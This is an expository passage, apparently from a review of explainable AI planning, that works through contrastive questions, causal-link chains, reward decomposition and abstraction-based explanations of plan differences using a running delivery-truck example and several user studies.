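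The classification is complete only because the planner in Sreedharan and colleagues' framework always finds the best policy and puts the chance of reaching the goal before cost. The planner can therefore reject an alternative only because it is less likely to reach the goal, or because it is equally likely to do so and costs at least as much. Costs also can't be negative, though Sreedharan and colleagues say that most of their results hold in other settings too.

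Many real planners do not meet these conditions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* allows for planners that run out of time and return a plan that works but is not the best. It distinguishes four possible results of comparing a plan with the person's alternative. The alternative may be worse or impossible, and the three claims cover both cases. If the alternative is better, the planner should report this and explain why. The fourth possibility is that each plan is better in one respect, such as saving time or saving fuel, and nobody has said which matters more. The explainer can then describe the trade-off but can't show that the planner's choice was right.

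Some questions fall outside the classification even if the planner is perfect. "How did you find this?" is about the search, which none of the three claims covers. "Is this goal the right one?" challenges the goal, which all three claims assume is right. If the grocer doesn't need his cereals until tomorrow, a proof that no round takes less than 35 minutes is correct but irrelevant.

Questions about what a step is for fit the classification awkwardly. "Why does T1 cross the bridge?" can mean "why is there no better plan without the bridge?", which the classification covers. But the person may want to know what the crossing achieves, and then the answer is that it gets the meat to the butcher in time. This ambiguity matters because almost half of the questions about plans in the 2021 study were of type FQ2, which asks why an action is in the plan.

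### How much work each question makes

Questions that sound alike can require very different amounts of checking. In the table, T2 is still in the workshop and the plan is T1's 35-minute round. For the question about a 90% chance, the bridge also closes without warning on one day in ten.

| Question | Foil | What the explainer must show | What the dispatcher must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why doesn't T1 go to the grocer and then straight to the butcher?" | one plan | The meat spoils. | 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, and the limit is 21 |
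| "Why doesn't T3 take the meat?" | every plan in which T3 carries the meat | None delivers it unspoiled. | T3 can't use the bridge, and the other road takes 25 minutes |
| "Why does it take more than 30 minutes?" | every plan that takes 30 minutes or less | No such plan works. | The meat has to go over the bridge (20 minutes), and the grocer adds at least 15 |
| "Why is there only a 90% chance of success?" | every policy with a better chance | There is none. | No other road gets the meat there within 21 minutes |
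| "Why this plan?" | every other plan | None takes less than 35 minutes. | every truck, order and return to the depot, unless one argument covers them all |

"Why this plan?" is the hardest question to answer because, as Chakraborti and colleagues observed, the plan has to be compared with every other plan. In this small example, the argument about the bridge and the grocer happens to cover them all, and the dispatcher can check it in a few seconds.

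There may be no such argument with ten customers. Some rounds spoil the meat, others miss the baker's deadline, and thousands more break no rule but take a few minutes longer. An explainer who groups the rounds by what is wrong with them needs a reason for each group. The dispatcher also has to make sure the groups together include every round, which she can't do by checking the reasons one at a time.

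If she asks "Why not start at the school?" instead, the explanation only has to rule out the tenth of the rounds that start there, and the baker's deadline rules out all of them. A foil doesn't always help this much. If she asks "Why not use the other truck?", the explanation still has to rule out every order of visiting the ten customers.

"Why is there no plan?" has the same problem. Sreedharan and colleagues treat it as a contrastive question whose foil is any policy the person might have expected to work. The explainer must rule out every possible sequence of actions to answer it. Fox and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to turn that search into a short argument.

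### When the person doesn't state the foil

The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, is said to have replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking may have wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* uses this story to show how an unstated foil can lead to a true answer to the wrong question. "Why does T1 cross the bridge?" is just as ambiguous, because the dispatcher may want T1 to avoid the bridge, cross it later, or leave the crossing to another truck.

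The easiest way to find the foil is to ask for it. In the 2021 study, participants could write a reason for each question. One asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should pick up the daughter. The question alone would not have shown what the participant had expected.

An explainer can also draw conclusions from which action the person asks about. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) assumes that people who ask "why this and not that?" pick the earliest action that surprised them, so the explanation can leave out the conditions that made earlier actions possible. This is a sensible guess, but it fails if someone accepted an earlier step without noticing that it was odd.

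If the foil remains unknown, the explainer can answer for every plausible foil at once. Winikoff does this for BDI agents, programs that choose actions based on their beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (courses of action they have committed to). His method builds an explanation for each possible foil and combines them, so the combined explanation omits a reason only if it is irrelevant to every foil.

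In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. It could also have borrowed a colleague's card, used the coffee machine in Ann's office, or gone to a shop. When asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six reasons, including that Ann is out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it didn't borrow a card instead, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it prefers using that one.

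In a user study, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

Combining the answers also requires a manageable list of foils. A BDI agent has one because a programmer wrote down its options at each choice. A planner has no such list, so answering for every possible foil means answering "Why this plan?".

Even a person who states a foil may not have said everything she means. Cashmore and colleagues describe a warehouse where a user asks why a robot called Tom drives away from a shelf without picking up the pallet there. The planner responds with a plan in which Tom does pick up the pallet, but then puts it straight back down and drives off. This meets the request as stated, but the user wanted Tom to deliver the pallet. Cashmore and colleagues therefore let users add conditions after seeing each result,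 so the foil becomes clear over several questions.

### Helping people to ask

All of this depends on the person asking questions. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to formulate them. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions.

*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argued that users need guidance in what to ask because they could think of infinitely many alternatives. One way to guide them is a menu. In the system by Cashmore and colleagues, users choose a formal question and fill in the actions. This also avoids translating everyday language into a formal question, which the team considered a major research problem in 2019. But users have to recognise their own question in a phrase like "Why is action A used in state S, rather than action B?".

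Fouilhé and colleagues instead used a language model to suggest questions. Whenever the user changes which goals the plan must meet, the model receives the goals, which of them the current plan achieves, and the conversation so far. It then writes one to three questions that the user can click on. Users can also type their own questions, which the model translates into formal ones. It correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91 of the 100 questions checked.

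In the main study, which tested explanations of conflicts between goals, participants with this interface took 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions. The study can't show whether the suggestions led to better questions, because the comparison group chose from a fixed menu, so nobody had to come up with questions without help.

The suggestions also seem to have influenced what people asked. Participants frequently picked one that appeared often, whether the plan could meet any more goals without giving up the current ones. This may be why they asked far more questions about whether something was possible than any other kind. That question was useful for their task, which was to fit in as many valuable activities as possible. But a dispatcher with a particular round in mind needs a question about that round, and the language model has no information about which one it is. If he clicks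 on a suggestion such as "Why not use T3?", he may get a correct answer and still believe that T1 should have gone to the grocer first.

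## Why is this action in the plan?

A dispatcher who asks "Why does T2 drive to the grocer?" may only want to know what the drive is for. A program can find this purpose by tracing each fact the drive makes true forward to the later actions that need it.

### From the action to the goal

A causal link connects two actions in a plan. In the notation of *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024), it is a triple ⟨a_p, f, a_c⟩, where the producer a_p makes the fact f true and the consumer a_c has f as a precondition. T2's 25-minute round consists of loading the meat and the cereals, driving to the grocer, unloading the cereals, driving on to the butcher and unloading the meat. One of its links is

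⟨drive to the grocer, T2 is at the grocer, unload the cereals⟩

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, combine such links into a proof that a step belongs in the plan. They write CR(s, p, s′) when step s produces the fact p for step s′, and Nec(s) when s is necessary. Two rules do most of the work:

∃g CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s)

∃s′, p [CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′)] ⇒ Nec(s)

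A step is necessary if it produces part of the goal, or if it produces something that another necessary step needs. For the drive to the grocer, the program works as follows:

1. It lists the facts that the drive makes true. There is only one, "T2 is at the grocer".
2. It looks for later actions that need this fact and finds two, unloading the cereals and driving on to the butcher.
3. It picks the unloading, which makes "the cereals are at the grocer" true.
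4. That fact is part of the goal, so the chain is complete.

The dispatcher then reads, "T2 drives to the grocer to unload the cereals there, and delivering the cereals is a goal." If the program had picked the other action in step 2, he would have read that T2 drives to the grocer because it continues from there to the butcher, where it has to deliver the meat. That explanation is also true, but he would rightly object that the direct road to the butcher is five minutes faster.

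Causal links can also explain the order of some steps. T2 can load only while "T2 is at the depot" is true, and driving away makes it false, so loading has to come first. For T1's 35-minute round, the links explain poorly why the butcher comes before the grocer. The link between those stops is that T1 has to be at the butcher to drive from there to the grocer. It leaves out the 21-minute limit, which the dispatcher needs to know about.

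### What a chain leaves open

Seegebarth and colleagues acknowledge that under these rules, "necessary" only means that the plan would fail without the step, and that a different plan may not contain it. For example, T2 could also reach the grocer by crossing the bridge and delivering the meat first. The chain therefore shows that the drive from the depot to the grocer is useful in this plan, but not that every plan needs that drive or that this plan is the best one.

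A chain can justify a pointless detour. Suppose T2 drives to the grocer, unloads nothing, returns to the depot and only then starts its round. The drive to the grocer puts T2 where the return trip starts, and the return trip puts it where the round starts. Every link is correct, and the chain ends at a goal. Removing only one of the two extra drives would break the plan, but removing both would save 20 minutes.

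*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* therefore describes a stricter requirement, that no group of actions in a plan may be redundant as a whole. The plan in which the warehouse robot picked up a pallet and put it straight back down would fail this requirement. To find a plan that meets it, the planner forbids one action from a redundant group, plans again and looks for redundant groups in the new plan.

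Forbidding an action also tests whether the goal depends on it. If T2 may not drive from the depot to the grocer, its best round goes over the bridge and takes 35 minutes, so the drive saves ten minutes but isn't necessary. If T1 may not cross the bridge, no round gets the meat to the butcher before it spoils. The causal chains for these two actions look much the same, since each drive takes a truck to a place where it can unload.

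This test is only as reliable as the planner. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a user asks why a car slows down on a short trip that it is supposed to finish quickly. When slowing down is forbidden, the planner finds no plan, and the user is told that none exists. But no algorithm can determine whether a plan exists for every problem of this type, so a planner may miss a plan that exists. The paper acknowledges that its explanations can be wrong for this reason.

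### Wiring a home theatre

*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) tested causal explanations in a study of 59 people who had to connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. An electronic assistant used text, speech and photographs to tell them which cable to plug in where. Thirty participants also saw two explanations at fixed points. The longer one gave the purpose of the current step, which was to get the video signal from the Blu-ray player to the television, and then traced the signal through an adapter, two cables and the amplifier.

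Afterwards, participants rated how certain they were that their setup would work. The average was 4.50 out of 5 with explanations and 4.66 without. People who had seen explanations also rated the assistant slightly lower, at 25.8 out of 30 compared with 27.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Bercher and colleagues suggest several reasons. Participants hadn't asked for the explanations, and they could easily have checked the setup by switching it on. Some may also have suspected that the experimenters were trying to fool them. In the comments, a few people praised the explanations, and others suggested showing them before the instruction instead of after it.

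Confidence was an odd measure, because some participants were "certain" about their setup although they had forgotten to connect some of the cables. An explanation that made them doubt their setup would have helped them. The study also left out the situation for which Bercher and colleagues had designed the explanations, in which a user asks about a step. The results show that unrequested explanations didn't increase confidence, but not whether a causal chain helps people judge a plan.

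### Too many chains

Finding one chain of reasons for a step is easy, because the planner that Seegebarth and colleagues used records a reason for almost every step it adds, but choosing a good chain is harder because there can be so many. They tested their program on a plan with 26 actions, which the planner had produced by breaking down 21 larger tasks. In two seconds for each of these 47 actions and tasks, the program found 961 explanations on average. For one of them, it found 8,147 before time ran out.

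The number of explanations for an action can grow exponentially with its distance from the goal. If two later actions relied on each action, an action ten links from the goal would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains connecting it to the goal. Each chain would be ten links long, so even one would be a long answer to "What is this for?".

The simplest remedy is to show only the shortest chain, since one chain is enough to establish a purpose. For T2's drive to the grocer, this is the chain about the cereals, which has two links, while the chain about the meat has three. But a short chain may tell the person very little, and Seegebarth and colleagues left the question of what makes one chain better than another to future user studies.

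A program can also group actions under larger tasks. Seegebarth and colleagues use the example of sending a photo from a phone. Opening the album lets the user select a photo, which lets them press "send by e-mail", and so on. If the first two actions form the task "display the picture" and the later ones form "send the picture", a single link between the two tasks can replace the details. The explanation keeps each task's links to the rest of the plan and omits those between the task's own parts.

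Goals can be grouped in the same way. If the goals are "the picture is attached" and "the e-mail is sent", the program may explain that the user has to send the picture because attaching it to an e-mail is a goal. Combining the two goals into "the recipient has the picture" gives a more sensible reason. However, someone has to write down these tasks and larger goals in advance, whereas a program can calculate causal links from any finished plan.

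The third remedy is to leave out what the person already knows. Someone who has taken hundreds of photos with his phone can be told to take a picture without hearing about each button. Strictly speaking, this leaves a gap in the proof that he has to fill himself.

*A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* formalizes this idea. The program selects facts from its own knowledge that, combined with what the person knows, logically imply a claim such as "this plan is valid". But as with model reconciliation, the dispatcher who had every fact and still overlooked the spoiled meat would receive an empty explanation.

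### When an action only sometimes works

If actions have uncertain outcomes, a causal chain can show that an action may lead to the goal, but not how often it will. That frequency may be the whole reason for choosing the action.

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. These have states, actions, a probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward ρ(s, a), which is negative for costs. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, called its value, V.

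Suppose both shops now have a delivery deadline and T2 may have to queue at either. Meat that arrives on time is worth 10 points and cereals 5. If T2 goes to the butcher first, the meat is on time on 90% of days and the cereals on 40%, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points on average. If it goes to the grocer first, the cereals are always on time but the meat only on 30% of days, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 8 points on average.

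Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain such a choice by how often it leads to situations that earn a reward. For a policy π that starts in state s₀, the expected number of visits to a state s′ is

λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

where δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and γ is a factor that can make later visits count for less. The value of the policy is then

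V = Σₛ λ(s) ρ(s, π(s))

Each term in this sum is a frequency multiplied by a reward. In the example, the meat contributes 9 points and the cereals contribute 2. A minimal sufficient explanation uses as few terms as possible to prove that the action is the best one, even if everything it omits earns the lowest possible reward, r_min:

V_MSE = Σ(included) λᵢrᵢ + Σ(omitted) λᵢr_min > Q(s₀, a) for every other action a

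Q(s₀, a) is the value of taking action a now and following the best policy afterwards. A late delivery earns nothing, so r_min is 0 and the meat alone gives 9 points. That is more than the 8 points for going to the grocer first, so the explanation can omit the cereals. The program puts the result into a sentence template, roughly "Going to the butcher first is likely to get the meat there on time about 0.9 times, which is higher than any other action."

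The program has proved its claim, but the dispatcher hasn't seen the proof. To check it, he would need to know what each delivery is worth and how the other round scores. The wording can also mislead him. Khan and colleagues call a frequency "higher" only if it is at least twice the next highest. If the grocer-first round delivered the meat on time on half of all days, the template would describe 0.9 as "as high as any other action".

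Khan and colleagues tested the method on advising students about courses and helping people with dementia wash their hands. For handwashing, they generated explanations for 382 situations, and none needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was almost as good as the best, and the choice therefore mattered less.

They also showed course recommendations to 37 students, and three of the recommendations came with generated explanations. In 59% of cases, the students said they could understand the explanation without further information. In many of the other cases, they wanted to know the frequencies for other actions, which they would have needed to compare the actions. Students disagreed with a recommendation 26 times, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of these cases. But every recommendation was the best according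 to the model, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped students spot a bad one.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions by what each is expected to earn for different purposes. They split the reward into named parts, so that the value of an action is also a sum of parts, and subtract one action's parts from the other's:

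Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

If driving also costs 0.2 points per minute for fuel, T2's two rounds compare like this:

| Part | Butcher first | Grocer first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat on time | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Cereals on time | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Fuel | −7 | −5 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The dispatcher can see what he gains and what he gives up. If he thinks the planner undervalues the cereals, he also knows which number to dispute.

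A comparison with dozens of parts would be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues keep only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the meat is enough, because 6 is more than 3 + 2. They then add just enough disadvantages to show that none of those advantages could be left out. The cereals are enough for this, so the explanation leaves out the fuel.

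Khan and colleagues' method would need both deliveries here. If everything except the meat had the worst possible result, the butcher-first round would score 9 − 7 = 2 points, less than the other round's 3. Juozapaitis and colleagues get a shorter explanation because they use the actual estimates for the parts they omit. But a dispatcher who sees only +6 for the meat and −3 for the cereals can't rule out that the hidden disadvantages make the other round better. He would also need to know that all the disadvantages total 5.

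The parts must also describe what the system will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues studied programs that learn these values by trial and error, and found that an earlier learning method got them wrong because it optimised each part separately. Before T2 leaves the depot, that method would count 9 points for the meat, as if T2 were going to the butcher first, and 5 for the cereals, as if it were going to the grocer first. Leaving fuel aside, the total would be 14 points, but the better round is worth only 11.

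In a simple computer game, a program trained in this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. It predicted that it would collect some gold later, but never went to get it. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoided this error by updating every part for the action that is best overall. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values if the program stores a separate value for every state and action, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

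The split can reveal problems that a single total would hide. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the program's decisions depended almost entirely on small extra rewards, such as those for flying slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. The simulator's designers had included these rewards to help programs learn. The penalty for crashing hardly affected the decisions, even just above the ground.

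Someone has to choose and name the parts of the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to do this. The model takes the reward's code and returns a version split into named parts. Software can check whether the parts add up to the original reward, but a person still has to judge whether a part called "safety" measures safety.

### What people made of these explanations

There is some evidence that splitting the reward helps people understand a system. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants who saw the reward's parts as bars scored significantly better on understanding how the program made decisions than those who didn't.

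A more recent study found less support for explanations based on rewards. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, showed about 200 people three clips of a simulated car on a motorway and, after each one, asked them to rank seven explanations of what the car had just done. Khan and colleagues' method came sixth. Participants preferred explanations that named facts about the situation, for example that the car would have hit something in its lane within two seconds and that the next lane was empty.

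The ranking has two weaknesses as a test of Khan and colleagues' method. All seven explanations had to follow the same pattern, "The car did this because...", so participants weren't judging the original templates. Participants also ranked the explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car, and nobody tested whether the explanations actually helped.

Still, their preference makes sense. A dispatcher who cares most about the meat can choose between the rounds once he learns that it arrives on time on 90% of days with one and 30% with the other. But he doesn't know that T2 loses the time in the grocer's queue, so it won't occur to him to ask the grocer for an earlier slot.

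## Why not a different plan?

When the dispatcher asks "Why not use T1?", the simplest way to answer is to work out that alternative. The planner solves the problem again under the condition that T1 takes the meat, and finds the 35-minute round over the bridge. The dispatcher can then see that his idea takes ten minutes longer than the 25-minute round with T2. He may still wonder why, and answering that requires a second method, which searches the planning problem for the cause.

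### Planning again with a condition added

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* turns the first method into a general procedure. The person's question implies a condition φ that the plan does not meet. Adding φ to the planning problem Π gives a restricted problem, written Π × φ, and every plan for it is also a plan for Π. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The user chooses one of the seven question types and fills in the actions.
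2. A program writes the condition into the planning problem.
3. The planner solves the restricted problem.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original problem.
5. The user sees both plans side by side and can ask another question about either.

Step 3 uses the same planner that made the first plan. Cashmore and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work, such as drilling oil wells, people would not accept an explanation from a planner or a problem description other than the ones they already trust. Step 4 is included for the same reason, because step 2 changes the problem description.

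Step 2 needs a trick. Many planners accept only facts, actions and goals, and "T1 has to take the meat" is none of these. The program therefore invents a fact, "T1 has delivered the meat", which is false at the start. It adds this fact to the effects of one action and to the goal G:

Eff⁺(unload the meat from T1 at the butcher) = old effects ∪ {T1 has delivered the meat}

G′ = G ∪ {T1 has delivered the meat}

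No other action makes the fact true, so every plan that reaches the new goal has to include this unloading. To forbid an action instead, such as T2 driving to the grocer, the program adds the fact "T2 has not driven to the grocer", which is true at the start and must still be true at the end. Driving there makes the fact false, and no action can make it true again.

If the user wants a different action at some point in the plan, the program keeps everything before that point, carries out the suggested action and has the planner work out the rest. In the warehouse problem, a user asks why the robot Tom prepares a shelf when he could pick up the pallet beside it. If Tom picks up the pallet, both robots will be carrying pallets. A robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, and can't unload onto an unprepared shelf, so the planner finds no way to finish.

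Keeping the first part of the plan can make an alternative look worse than it is. Suppose a dispatcher asks why a truck doesn't go to the school after its third stop. The comparison keeps the first three stops, which the planner chose to suit a different fourth stop. A route planned to reach the school fourth might start with different stops.

The conditions that users add over several questions amount to a single, more complicated one:

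Π × φₓ = ((Π × φ₁) × φ₂) … × φₙ

A user can single out any valid plan by adding enough conditions, so someone with a complete round in mind can eventually compare that exact round with the planner's.

### Requests that the planner meets only on paper

A plan can meet a condition without serving its purpose, as when Tom picked up a pallet only to put it straight back down. Something similar happens when a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. In the new plan, Tom makes a detour to prepare the shelf, but nobody uses it and the rest of the work stays the same. The total time rises from 20 minutes to 23.

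*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes a stricter encoding that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. Each fact the action produces gets a marked copy, and any later action that uses a marked fact also marks the facts it produces. At least one part of the goal must be marked at the end, so a chain of causal links has to connect the suggested action to the goal.

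Even the stricter encoding is not enough. With it, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, immediately picks it up again and takes it to its destination, for a total of 29 minutes. The chain is complete, because Tom could not have put the pallet down on an unprepared shelf, but the stop is as pointless as before. A user who reads only the totals would conclude that preparing shelf 4 adds three minutes or nine, depending on the encoding, when she probably had some third plan in mind.

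### What if the person's plan is better?

If the planner always finds the best plan, the alternative can at best tie with the original plan, because every plan for the restricted problem was also available in the original problem. Fox and colleagues would usually accept a tie as an answer. The system should report a tie, since the dispatcher then loses nothing by choosing the alternative.

If the planner ran out of time, however, the alternative may be better than the original plan. Suppose the planner returned a 140-minute round for the ten customers, and the dispatcher asks why the round doesn't start at the baker. Requiring it to start there rules out nine tenths of the possible orders, so the planner has less to search and may now find a round of 132 minutes. That round is also valid for the original problem, so the first one was not optimal.

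The system should report that the dispatcher's suggestion led to a better plan, which saves eight minutes and replaces the old one. A justification of the 140-minute round would be wrong, however plausible it sounded. The planner may have missed the better round simply because it ran out of time, in which case nothing in the planning problem explains the miss. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that experts sometimes ask questions because they know the work well and suspect that they can improve on the plan.

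An alternative that turns out worse than the plan proves less than one that turns out better, because the planner may have missed a better version of it. If the best round it finds with the baker first takes 150 minutes, there may still be one that takes 135. An honest report would be "the best round found with the baker first takes 150 minutes", not "starting at the baker takes at least 150 minutes". Similarly, if the planner finds no plan at all, one may still exist.

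Adding a condition can also make planning slower. It rules out some plans, but it may leave many partial plans that look promising and can't be completed, and it may change the order in which the planner tries options. The quality of the alternative plan can therefore depend partly on luck.

An alternative that loses the comparison may still be a good choice. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes an interface for planning jointly with a computer. The interface allows alternatives that score worse than the suggested plan, because the user may prefer them. For example, a dispatcher who needs T2 for another job may prefer to use T1, even if it takes ten minutes longer.

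### A difference without a reason

Cashmore and colleagues compare two plans by listing the actions that stayed the same, those removed, those added and the difference in cost. In their warehouse example, the user wants the robot Tom to deliver a pallet that the other robot, Jerry, delivers in the original plan. The new plan replaces four actions with four others and takes 1.5 minutes longer.

For "Why not use T1?", the list would show that T1's drives to the butcher and back to the grocer replace T2's drives to the grocer and on to the butcher, and that the round takes ten minutes longer. This doesn't help the dispatcher who never worked out that the meat would spoil. He can see that T1 goes to the butcher first, but he expected it to go to the grocer first, and nothing in the list rules that out.

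He could ask again, this time about the grocer-first round, and learn that no such plan exists for T1. But he would still have to find the reason himself. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show what causes the difference. They add that the two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question, which would be a particular problem in a long plan.

### Dropping details until the difference disappears

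Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for the cause of the difference between the two plans by removing details from the planning problem. A program removes a detail from both versions of the problem, with and without the dispatcher's condition, and plans both again. If the two new plans are equally good, the detail was a cause of the difference. They exclude the condition itself, because the answer "because you insisted on T1" is true but useless.

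The program can remove four kinds of detail. Each of them offers a way to get T1 past the grocer in time:

- **A fact, wherever it occurs.** If the problem no longer distinguishes refrigerated trucks from others, T1 can carry meat as well as T2 can.
- **A precondition.** If meat doesn't have to be fresh on delivery, T1 can deliver it spoiled.
- **A duration.** If driving can take as little time as the planner likes, T1 arrives before the meat spoils.
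- **A timed event.** The meat spoils after 21 minutes whatever the trucks do. The program turns this event into an action that the planner has to include but can schedule freely, for instance after the delivery.

Removing a detail has to leave every plan for the original problem valid, though it may allow new ones. A simplified problem that meets this condition is called an abstraction. Some deletions break the condition. Suppose the driver has to lock the depot gate, which is possible only when T1 is not at the depot. If a program deletes the effect that driving away makes "T1 is at the depot" false, the driver can never lock the gate, and the simplified problem is harder than the original.

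The finished explanation describes what would happen if the meat didn't spoil: T1 could go to the grocer first and would also need only 25 minutes. This is much more useful to the dispatcher than the list of changed actions, because it contains the round he had in mind and the fact that rules it out, which he knew but hadn't applied. Sreedharan and colleagues also drop details from planning problems, but to leave the person less to check.

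### How good is a cause?

Removing the wrong detail can make any two plans equal. If nobody has to deliver anything, T1 and T2 both finish in no time, but "because there are deliveries to make" doesn't explain why T1 is slower. Krarup and colleagues therefore score a removal in two ways, and they give the formulas in their 2026 user study. Write M(π) for the cost of a plan and D for the difference in cost between two plans:

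D(π₁, π₂) = |M(π₁) − M(π₂)|

Let π be the best plan, πᶜ the best plan that meets the person's condition c, and α the removed detail. A subscript α marks the plans found after the removal. The first score, convergence, is the share of the cost difference that disappears:

Conv(Π, Πᶜ, α) = 1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ)

The second, perturbation, measures how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan:

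Pert(Π, α) = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

The ideal cause has a convergence of 1, meaning it accounts for the whole difference between the two plans, and a perturbation of 0, meaning the planner's own plan takes as long as it did before. For "Why not T1?", the planner's plan π takes 25 minutes and the alternative πᶜ takes 35, so the difference D(π, πᶜ) is 10 minutes.

Without the spoiling limit, T1 can go to the grocer first and finish in 25 minutes. T2 still takes 25 minutes. Convergence is 1 − 0/10 = 1 and perturbation is 0/25 = 0.

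If the drive between the grocer and the butcher takes no time, either truck can reach the grocer after ten minutes and be at the butcher immediately, with the meat still fresh. Both rounds take ten minutes, so convergence is again 1. But T2's round has shrunk from 25 minutes to 10, so perturbation is 15/25 = 0.6. The dispatcher would correctly learn that T1 could keep up with T2 if the two shops were next door, though in the real town they are not.

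| Detail removed | Best round | Best round with T1 | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spoiling limit | 25 min | 25 min | 1 | 0 |
| drive between grocer and butcher | 10 min | 10 min | 1 | 0.6 |
| both deliveries | 0 min | 0 min | 1 | 1 |
| weight limit on the bridge | 25 min | 35 min | 0 | 0 |

The weight limit scores 0 for convergence because T1 is light enough to cross anyway. For T3 it matters, but the score is hard to interpret. T3 has no plan at all, so πᶜ doesn't exist and has no cost. Krarup and colleagues set the difference to M(π) + γ in such cases, where γ is a penalty larger than the cost of any plan that might turn up. If T3 could cross the bridge, it would reach the butcher in 20 minutes and finish in 35, against 25 for T2. That gives

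Conv = 1 − 10 / (25 + γ)

Convergence is about 0.85 with a penalty of 40 and 0.99 with a penalty of 1,000, but T3 would still lag behind T2 by the same ten minutes in both cases. Convergence is therefore a poor measure of how much of T3's problem comes from the bridge.

The formula also answers a more demanding question than a dispatcher may have asked. If he wants to know why T3 can't make the delivery, the weight limit is a complete answer, because without it T3 could. The weight limit gets only a partial score because T3 would still be slower than T2. The spoiling limit gets the full score of 1 because removing it makes T3 as fast as T2, since T3 can then drive past the grocer in 25 minutes.

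### What a blind search turns up

The 2024 paper tests its method with a simple search. The program tries removing each detail on its own, then each pair, and so on, until the two plans cost the same or nearly the same. If several removals work, it chooses the one with the fewest details, breaking ties by the smallest change in the original plan's cost.

On a two-truck version of the delivery problem, the program found a first cause in 20 seconds. It then examined 585 combinations of details. Of these, 489 made the plans equal in cost, but only eight were optimal by the paper's standard, so equal cost is a very weak test of a good explanation.

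Even an optimal cause can be confusing. The first one the program found was the fact that records which truck the meat is in. Without that fact, the driver can take the meat past the grocer in T1 while T2 stands at the depot and keeps the meat cold from there. Both scores are perfect, because T1 now takes 25 minutes and the original plan is unchanged. But no dispatcher would be satisfied with "T1 is slower because it matters which truck the meat is in". Another of the eight was the spoiling limit, but the scores give no reason to prefer it.

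Sometimes one detail is not enough. In a harder version of the problem, only one of two drivers is qualified to drive the refrigerated truck, and the condition requires the other driver to make the deliveries with T1. The first optimal cause combined the distinction between refrigerated and other trucks with the rule about which driver may drive which truck.

The search can also be slow. In one problem, a planetary rover had lost its abilities to sample soil and rock, and the program took almost three hours (10,295 seconds) to find that both were missing. Krarup and colleagues consider this acceptable for ground teams who spend several hours planning a single day for a rover, but not for a conversation.

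### How people explain the same differences

A search that finds hundreds of causes needs some way to choose among them. Krarup and colleagues therefore studied which causes people name. They gave 20 participants four planning tasks: the delivery with three trucks, a satellite taking images, the construction of two houses and a rover collecting samples. Participants saw the best plan for each task and then two added conditions that made it worse or impossible. They wrote down why each condition had that effect, which produced 160 explanations.

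Two coders classified 123 of these explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive. In the satellite task, for example, the satellite has to use both instruments because one of them can take only one of the two kinds of image required. An explanation that gave this reason counted as causal, while "more steps are involved" counted as descriptive.

The researchers then looked for the detail that each participant had cited, removed it from a formal version of the task and calculated both scores. They could do this for 151 explanations, or 94%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost any mention of a road, a time limit or a piece of equipment corresponds to something that a program can remove. The researchers extracted details from descriptive explanations too, so an explanation could fail only if it mentioned almost nothing in the task.

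The 151 explanations cited 265 details, counting repetitions. Removing the cited detail made the two plans equal in 60% of cases, and in 79.9% of those, it also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. This suggests that people usually look for a reason within the situation they are given rather than imagine a very different one.

The 79.9% figure is somewhat uncertain, however. It corresponds to 127 of 159 causes, but the paper's itemised list adds up to 144. The list also includes "longer travel time" among the causes that do not affect the original plan, although T2's round would also get shorter if driving took no time.

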